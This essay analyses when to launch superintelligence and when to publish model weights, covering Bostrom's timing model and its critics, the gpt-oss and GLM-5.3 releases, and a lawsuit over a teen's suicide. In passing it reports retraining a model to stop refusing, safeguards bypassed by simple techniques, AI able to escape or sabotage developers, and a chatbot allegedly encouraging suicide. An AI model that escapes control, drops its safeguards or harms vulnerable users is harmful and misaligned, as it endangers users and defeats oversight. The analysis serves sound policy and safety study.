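Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is 18.6%. The developers should then wait 9.4 years if launching today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and eight months if the chance would be 20%. If research cuts the risk by only 5% a year, further waiting achieves less, so *p*\*, the chance of extinction the developers should accept, rises to 32%.

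However, the 2.5% death rate is too high for short waits. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. At 2.5%, 200 million people would die in the first year. The figures conflict because the model gives a child and a 90-year-old the same chance of dying this year, whereas real death rates start low and climb steeply with age.

With 0.8% in the formula, *p*\* falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the wait in the 50% case grows from 9.4 years to about 20. Today's population would grow older and die faster during the wait, so the right answer under Bostrom's other assumptions is somewhere in between. Correcting one input changes the results this much, which is a good reason not to take the exact waiting times literally. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also recommends "not fixating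 too much on all the specific numbers".

Progress in ordinary medicine would also lower the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

### What an extra thousand years is worth

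The 97% limit is based on valuing a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom also tries making each year worth 3% less than the one before. An average of 1,400 years of life then counts as about 33 years, and an average of 40 counts as about 18.

He then adds two assumptions. One is that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. The other is that extra years have diminishing value, so ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. If waiting does nothing to reduce the risk, his formulas give the following limits. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

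| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success, all counted equally | 97% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| Life is twice as good after success | 72% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% |

A fairly ordinary discount rate cuts Bostrom's famous figure by more than half. The limits on acceptable extinction risk are still very high, so he says these adjustments do not overturn his basic result.

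The acceptable risks may stay high because the model allows for too little caution. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. In the version with diminishing value, doubling a lifespan makes it 2^0.74, or about 1.67, times as valuable. Someone with these preferences should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which is hardly more believable than accepting the coin flip. Bostrom took the 0.74 from studies in health economics, and it's doubtful that it applies to a gamble between dying today and living for over a thousand years.

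### Jones's limits when the prize is wealth

The economist Charles Jones gets much lower limits on acceptable extinction risk when AI makes people richer instead of longer-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year of use but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. Society has to decide how many years to run it. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

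The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, or 10%/1% = 10.

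How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Jones measures this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure in economics.

| Risk aversion | Annual risk | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
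| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | None | None |

With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Society should then accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping ratio is 5. Americans are already above that ratio, so they should not use the AI at all.

With a coefficient of 2, an average American's utility in Jones's model is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. If death counts as zero, no amount of money could justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Extra years of life avoid this limit because they are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI greatly reduces death rates.

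Bostrom's high limits therefore depend on a cure for aging. A developer whose models mainly make office work faster cannot use his argument to justify a 30% chance of extinction, or even a 10% chance if people are as risk-averse as in the bottom rows of Jones's table. A developer that expects to cure aging would have to say how likely the cure is, and how likely people are to find one without superintelligence.

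Mistakes in code can also change conclusions about timing. In 2024, the economist Tom Houlden published *The AI Dilemma*, a summary and extension of Jones's model. The next year, he reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which the best decision was to pause.

### Build fast, release slowly

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly until they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pause briefly before deploying it widely. For his purposes, he does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

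Researchers can learn much more about a system's safety once they can study it directly. Bostrom assumes that safety work would initially cut the risk by 70% a year, for about four months. The rate would then drop to 25% for a year, to between 5% and 10% for the next five years, and finally to 2%. The best pause before launch is often about 1.3 years, which is when the two fastest stages end. If developers test the system during the pause, they can also launch earlier or later depending on the results.

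Bostrom considers a case in which AGI is five years away, a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research before AGI cuts that risk by 5% a year. On that timetable, the developers should launch after about five years and nine months, when the risk is 9.4%. If they could build AGI immediately, they should pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. The higher risk means about 86 million more expected deaths, but launching four and a half years earlier could prevent roughly 250 million deaths at the current rate. For people now alive, building AGI sooner therefore has the better expected outcome, if safety research advances as quickly during the pause as Bostrom assumes. He chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

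In these models, AI can cause extinction only when its developers launch it. Bostrom considers a pause during which other dangers grow, such as new weapons, and acknowledges that a real launch may be gradual. But a system that can escape or sabotage its developers' work is dangerous even before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so building AGI sooner would make that part of the danger arrive earlier.

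Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could drive research into secret military programs or toward less careful countries, add paperwork without adding safety, or become a permanent ban. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He adds that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

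### Killing everyone or killing 97%

Bostrom writes in footnote 21 that the probability of doom could more generally stand for "the expected fraction of the human population that dies". A critic noticed that this makes two very different launches equivalent. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, while the second is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Both give an expected average of 42 years per person, so both narrowly beat 40 years for everyone.

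It helps to separate out a third case, in which someone has already picked the survivors:

| Launch | Each person's chance of death | People who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 97% | Everyone or nobody |
| Random draw | 97% | 240 million |
| Chosen survivors | None for 3% of people, certain for the rest | 240 million |

Choosing the survivors is unfair for a reason Peter Diamond gave. In his example, two people want a benefit that they cannot share. Giving it to one of them outright produces the same total as tossing a coin, but the coin gives both a chance. A random draw is likewise fairer than a list of survivors. But we cannot use Diamond's argument to rank the random draw against the shared gamble, because everyone has the same 3% chance of survival in both.

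Those two differ in whether people live and die together. Economists who study collective risks disagree about how much this should matter, and in which direction. Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that a planner should care about inequality in how people's lives actually turn out. If everyone is sure to share the same fate, there is no such inequality, and the planner can respect people's own attitudes to the gamble. In a random draw, the planner knows beforehand that most people will end up with nothing.

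A simple version of this idea takes the square root of each person's remaining years, which gives more weight to people with few years left. The random draw is then as bad as a world in which everyone has 15 months to live. The shared gamble is still equivalent to 42 years each, because everyone has the same number of years left whether it succeeds or fails. So a planner who dislikes inequality could accept the shared gamble and still be horrified by the random draw.

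A planner who cares about humanity's future would rank them the other way round. The random draw leaves 240 million people, about as many as lived in the Roman era, and they could have children and rebuild. The shared gamble will probably leave nobody. The critic therefore argued that the shared gamble is worse than the random draw, and since the random draw is plainly horrible, the shared gamble must be too.

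Public opinion only partly supports this argument. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, but that most do once they imagine that the survivors' descendants would have a very long and good future.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure was meant to show only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under his assumptions, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were identical, and that choosing who dies at random produces extremely unequal outcomes.

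The point about inequality is good, but the point about killing is weaker. The critic's example works just as well if the 97% die as a known side effect of the launch, because a developer who knew that its product would kill 7.8 billion people could hardly defend itself by saying that it didn't intend their deaths.

Bostrom's more complex models have the same problem, with smaller numbers. If developers launch at an 18.6% risk of extinction, the footnote's equivalent is a product that is certain to kill about 1.5 billion people and give the rest very long lives. Kent's test for the particle collider made the same kind of comparison, using 120 certain deaths. One can reply that a risk shared by everyone is fairer than certain death for some, but that means accepting that average life expectancy doesn't settle the matter.

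### Averages hide the young

Average life expectancy can rise even when a launch lowers it for many people. Someone who has *L* years left without a launch, and would have *S* years after a successful one, gains from a launch only if the extinction risk is below 1 − *L*/*S*.

| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success gives 100 years | Limit if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
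| 60 | 40% | 96% |
| 40 | 60% | 97% |
| 9 | 91% | 99% |

The highest extinction risk worth taking is nearly the same for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old if a successful launch would leave everyone with 1,400 years to live, but it differs sharply between them if the figure is 100 years. Suppose the younger half of the population has 60 years left and the older half has 20, for an average of 40. In the 100-year case, a launch with a 50% risk of extinction gives everyone an expected 50 years. The average rises by ten years, but each young person loses ten expected years and each old person gains 30.

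Bostrom recognizes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that giving priority to the worse off, a view called prioritarianism, strengthens the case for speed. In the example, counting each old person's years twice raises the highest acceptable risk from 60% to 67%. Concern for the vulnerable here leads people to accept a greater risk to young people's lives, although it usually makes people more cautious.

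This result depends on judging who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If the launch fails, a five-year-old will have had five years of life and an 80-year-old will have had 80. Someone who prioritizes whoever ends up with the shortest life will worry most about the child.

Bostrom discusses a related "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He accepts that this view would justify waiting significantly longer, but he rejects it. He suspects that people undervalue life after 70 because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is fair evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that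 they would want to risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer. Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, since the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

### Surgery without consent

A heart patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence, because it would expose all eight billion people to the danger at once. Many of them would be healthy 20-year-olds, who are far from needing risky heart surgery.

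The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's central objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", an omission he calls "shockingly elitist". He thinks an ordinary person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Neither Häggström nor Bostrom offers a survey to show what risk people would accept.

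Consent is hard to apply to risks that everyone has to share. Häggström's earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), discusses a dilemma that Sven Ove Hansson raised about large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. If they have no veto, some people will face risks they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which well-informed voters consider the risk. In his later essay, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

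A majority vote would still allow some people to gamble with the lives of others. In the example with a prize of 100 years, the old could outvote the young if there were slightly more of them, and small children could not vote at all. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy, would consider the objections of the young people who lost the vote.

Voters would also have to decide whether they were approving one launch or many. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who put his limit at a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI. If developers accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases.

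Bostrom might answer that nobody consented to waiting either. Somebody dying of cancer this year could lose their only chance of a cure because healthier people wanted more time for safety research. Their claim to that chance is serious, but it differs from other people's claim not to be killed. We generally let dying patients try dangerous experimental drugs, but we do not let them make their neighbors take the drugs.

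Replying to a similar objection, Bostrom said that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He wanted to examine the consequences of different choices without settling who should make them, which is a reasonable separation. He also expected that the real decision would probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so the practical question was how people might nudge it. But the surgery analogy is persuasive partly because we imagine a patient who has agreed to the operation, and Bostrom's calculation includes no such agreement.

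### Everyone who has not been born

The paper's most important assumption is that only existing people count. At the current death rate, delaying a launch by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths. On that assumption, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. But Bostrom once estimated conservatively that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If they count as much as existing people, the same delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about six in a billion.

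The person-affecting calculation would also have favored terrible gambles in the past, since everyone alive in 1800 was going to die too. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction to pursue a cure for aging that never came, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving all ten gambles.

Bostrom told his critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He thinks it might deserve some weight alongside other moral theories, like one party in a parliament, and that it is normal in philosophy to work out what each theory implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether future people exist.

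Häggström calls the restriction a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it when challenged. The charge is partly unfair. The paper's subtitle includes "for Existing People", and Bostrom states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. When another critic predicted that people would quote the paper selectively, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

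But some of his conclusions are stronger than the calculation allows. On his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, whereas the forum version says that this "becomes plausible". Both versions call the Russian roulette comparison "misplaced" without limiting the claim to people now alive, but they give no reason to accept it to readers who also care about people who might live later.

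## Releasing model weights that cannot be recalled

AI companies already make a decision they cannot take back when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then copy, run and alter the model. A company can delete its own copy later, but not the copies on other people's computers.

ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models. Users send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen the safeguards or switch a model off. A developer gives up all of these choices when it publishes the weights. Publication is therefore irreversible in the sense that it closes off later decisions, even if the model never hurts anyone.

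### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of processor time, but its weights take up only about 65 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the company released the models to speed up safety research, to help smaller organizations and emerging markets that could not afford or adapt proprietary models, and to encourage people around the world to build on open models made in the United States. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) adds a reputational reason, which is that OpenAI could stop being on the "wrong side of history" about openness while still keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

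OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that it would then have no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said in July that the company needed to run more safety tests before releasing the models, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

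Developers had usually tested open models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests, which shows little about a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could. They imagined attackers with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

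The OpenAI team first trained the model to stop refusing. The retrained model complied with almost every unsafe request, and its general abilities hardly suffered. The team then trained it specifically in biology and in cybersecurity, but it still generally did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in its Preparedness Framework. In biology it did slightly better than existing open models on some tests, so the release might have made attackers a little more capable. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

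This was a much better test than counting refusals, because it examined the model attackers could have instead of the one OpenAI was publishing. It also means the decision rested almost entirely on the model not being capable enough to do severe harm, since its trained refusals would have been no protection if it were.

The study measured what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025, but the weights will still be available in 2030, when people may know much better ways to retrain them. However, attackers in 2030 will probably have far stronger models to choose from and little reason to use this one, so the added danger may fade even though the release can't be undone.

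OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in its gpt-oss models after the release. If someone finds a flaw in a hosted model, the developer can fix it for every user. If someone finds a flaw in gpt-oss, OpenAI can use what it learns to build its next model, and careful users may install a corrected version, but attackers can keep the original.

### Four releases in the summer of 2026

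By the summer of 2026, the strongest open models were much closer to the level at which OpenAI's argument would no longer hold. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and that its hacking abilities were similar to those of a closed Anthropic model released in February. A month later another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi K3, which CAISI found was better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

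Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, also published the weights of a model called Inkling in July. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release "irreversible" and explains how the company reached its decision. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and retrained the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed.

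On August 14, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

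According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners before publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. But a company can't check the identity of people who run a downloaded copy, as it can for people who use its own servers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also acknowledged that the model could help defenders.

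More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought this weakened the case for banning them. On October 30, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize. This does not show that open models were responsible, but the earlier absence of known attacks was also weak evidence of their safety, because people who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. A developer that publishes weights will therefore find it harder to learn whether the release was a mistake, and cannot recall the weights if it was.

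### Switching off a hosted model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The day after the withdrawal, Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers, according to Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026). The weights were public three days later, and the US government had no way to recall them, though it had been able to take Anthropic's models offline.

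In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company lost a few weeks of sales but could still decide what to do with the earlier model.

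Switching off a hosted model prevents further harm from that model but does not undo earlier harm, such as the theft of files or the death of someone who followed lethal advice. Competitors may also have already trained their own models on its answers. Switching it off works only while the weights stay secret, because a thief who published them would turn the hosted model into an open one without any of the tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

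### What a year of waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed the value of being able to change a decision later, using the choice between developing land and preserving it. A landowner who waits can still dam a valley next year, but flooding it is permanent. If people will learn more about what the valley is worth, even an owner who is not risk-averse has a reason to delay. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

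The OECD explains that this kind of option value depends on the combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Imagine that a developer has to decide whether to publish the weights of a new model. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe, in which case the release is worth +10, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the release is worth −80. The expected value of releasing it now is

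0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = +1

Never releasing the model is worth 0, so a developer who considers only these two options should release it.

Now suppose that the developer can wait a year, at a cost of 2, and will then know whether the model is safe. It will publish a safe model and keep a dangerous one to itself. The expected value of waiting is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = +7

| Decision | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
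|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −80 | +1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, then decide | +8 | −2 | +7 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | +8 | −82 | −1 |

Waiting a year has an expected value 6 higher than immediate release, because it avoids an expected loss of 8 from dangerous models, while the delay lowers expected value by 2. If the developer learns nothing during the year, it then faces the same gamble and has lost 2 by waiting, so immediate release would have been better.

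All of these figures are ordinary expected values, and the calculation handles this kind of irreversibility correctly as long as the analyst includes the decision the developer could make next year. The harm is hidden when the analyst considers only a single choice between releasing and not releasing. The +1 is correct arithmetic, and an analyst could present it to a board without mentioning that a +7 was available. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence avoids this mistake because developers in it can wait while safety research lowers the risk.

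Real tests are less reliable than the one in the example. Suppose the year's testing catches only some dangerous models but never rejects a safe one. If it catches a fraction *d* of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth

−1 + 8*d*

That is more than +1 whenever *d* is above one quarter, so a test that misses most dangerous models can still justify a year's delay. If a two-week delay loses a twenty-sixth as much value as a year's delay, it is worthwhile even when testing catches only one dangerous model in a hundred.

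But *d* counts only the dangerous models that the developer would hold back. When Z.ai announced its tests of GLM-5.3, it also announced roughly when it would publish the weights. If no result would have stopped the release, the tests had no option value, although the company could still use the time before release to improve its safeguards.

A developer can also learn by hosting the model first. Suppose it does this for a year and gives up 1 in benefits that only open weights would bring. If the model is safe, the developer publishes the weights, for a total of +9. If the model is dangerous, it does some harm before anyone notices and switches it off. If that harm is 5, the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 5 = +7.6, which is better than waiting, but if it is 20, the plan is worth +6.1, which is worse. Hosting is therefore a good way to learn only when early harm is small and the developer can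 detect it.

Including option value still leaves open whether the −80 stands for money that insurers will repay or for deaths.

### Adopting a technology gradually

Society faces a slower version of the developer's decision, because a new technology spreads through one industry after another. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models this decision. In the model, a technology such as generative AI raises productivity, but people may misuse it in ways that cause large social damage. Industries that depend on it may be unable to return to their old methods after a disaster. Society learns over time how serious the danger is.

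Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt such a technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Industries that wait can still decide not to adopt it if evidence of danger emerges, and if years pass without a disaster, people have more reason to think the technology is safe.

They also find that faster technological progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. An AI system that can do twice as much useful work may also do twice as much damage, so adopting it too early becomes a worse mistake. In their model, rapid AI progress can therefore be a reason to wait, although people often see it as a reason not to.

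Companies left to themselves adopt AI at the wrong time if they do not pay for all the damage they cause. Anthropic's limited liability raised the same problem. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule applying equally to every industry would help but would generally not be enough. The right time to adopt AI may be different for video games than for power stations.

Publishing weights makes gradual adoption difficult. A developer cannot publish a tenth of a model to see what happens, and once the weights are out, it cannot stop a particular industry from using them. But it can take smaller steps beforehand. Thinking Machines Lab suggests starting with monitored access to a hosted model, allowing vetted defenders to use it, and letting customers retrain it on the company's computers. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

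Thinking Machines Lab recognizes that that approach has a drawback. People learn to defend themselves against powerful models by working with them, but anyone who gets access could also misuse them. The company also warns that the steps have to be quick, or the lessons will be out of date before anyone can use them.

### What people lose by waiting

In the worked example, waiting lowers the payoff by 2 whether or not the model is safe. Some of that loss may be permanent, unlike revenue that the developer can earn next year. If a model would have helped doctors save patients this year, releasing it next year will be too late for those patients.

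OpenAI suggested in its model card that open models might matter most in global health, where cost and privacy can rule out hosted ones. A clinic that cannot send its records abroad could run gpt-oss on its own equipment. OpenAI also stated that the models were not intended for diagnosing or treating disease, so it would be hard to estimate how many deaths a delay would have caused, but that is not a reason to assume there would have been none.

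Waiting also stops being worthwhile if the danger is unlikely enough. If the model in the example has a 1% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%, immediate release is worth +9.1 and waiting is worth +7.9. Someone who always favors delay because release is irreversible would still wait, giving up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.8. The two options are equal when the chance of danger is 2.5%.

Defenders of open weights argue that restricting them could cause another lasting harm, by leaving a few companies in control of a technology that everyone depends on. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. A company or government that gained enough power over AI might be able to stop anyone from taking that power away.

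The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 lends some support to this argument. A government that can order a developer to switch off a dangerous model can also order it to switch off a useful one. Anthropic's customers lost access for almost three weeks, whereas a business running an open model on its own computers could have kept working. The ability to recall a model therefore protects the public only to the extent that the people who have that power use it well.

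Open weights also let outsiders do research that they cannot do through a chat window. They can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same system, whereas a hosted model can change or disappear halfway through a study. OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because it hoped researchers would study whether such reasoning reveals misbehavior.

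Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies made the broader case for open weights in a letter of July 24, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter was prompted by the success of Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

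Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that did not sign. Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never wanted a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily favors defenders, particularly in biology, where an attacker with a good enough model might be able to weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even if everything went well.

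Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from field to field. A software company can send customers a fix for a flaw within days, but nobody can vaccinate eight billion people that fast. An argument that works for cybersecurity may therefore fail for biology, and the same model may be capable in both fields.

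### When similar models are already public

Holding back a model achieves little if attackers can download one that is just as good. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the US stopped releasing open-weight models, the rest of the world would use Chinese models with weaker safeguards. If businesses and universities built their systems around those models, a later American release might not win them back.

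If similar models are already available, a new release adds less harm, but it also adds less benefit. Suppose an open model already provides 90% of the benefits and 90% of the harms in the worked example. The new model then adds +1 if it is safe and −8 if it is dangerous, and waiting reduces the value by 0.2. Releasing it now is worth +0.1 and waiting is worth +0.7, so waiting is still better, because every number is a tenth of what it was.

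The argument succeeds if existing models already provide a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If they provide 99% of the harm but only 90% of the benefit, releasing the new model now is worth +0.82 and waiting is worth +0.7. This is plausible in some cases, because a criminal may need only one capable model, whereas customers gain from several competing ones. But a new model can be easier to misuse than its predecessors, for instance because it runs on cheaper equipment. Thinking Machines Lab looked for such differences in Inkling and did not treat the existence of equally capable models as sufficient reason for release.

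Competitors also limit how long a developer can keep a capability from the public. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, as Hedlin notes. If another company will publish an equally capable model in six months, a developer that withholds its own weights for a year delays public access to the capability by only six months.

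A six-month delay can still be valuable if people use it. The institute (AISI) pointed out that defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic had limited the release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In such a case, the delay helps reveal whether a release would be dangerous and also makes the eventual release less harmful, because attackers can no longer exploit the flaws that defenders have repaired.

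OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both compared their models with the open models then available. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because, they explained, so little can be done once weights are public. The comparison measures marginal risk, which can stay small while the total risk grows. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, and since nobody can withdraw it, the baseline never goes down. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, even though the danger doubles after 15 releases. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2025, would show the accumulated increase.

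## Deaths linked to chatbots and the lives said to be saved

OpenAI can change ChatGPT after something goes wrong, but the change can't help a user who has already died. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

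### Adam Raine

Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing the family, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. His parents also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in them. According to Fortune (2025), they say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company cared more about keeping users engaged. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

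The Raines' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes seven claims. Four concern defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and a fifth concerns unfair business practices. The other two are a wrongful death claim for the family's losses and a "survival action", which lets Adam's estate bring claims that he could have brought himself.

OpenAI responded in court that November, calling the death a tragedy but saying it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used ChatGPT. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that Adam had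 used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reported. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenagers may be in distress.

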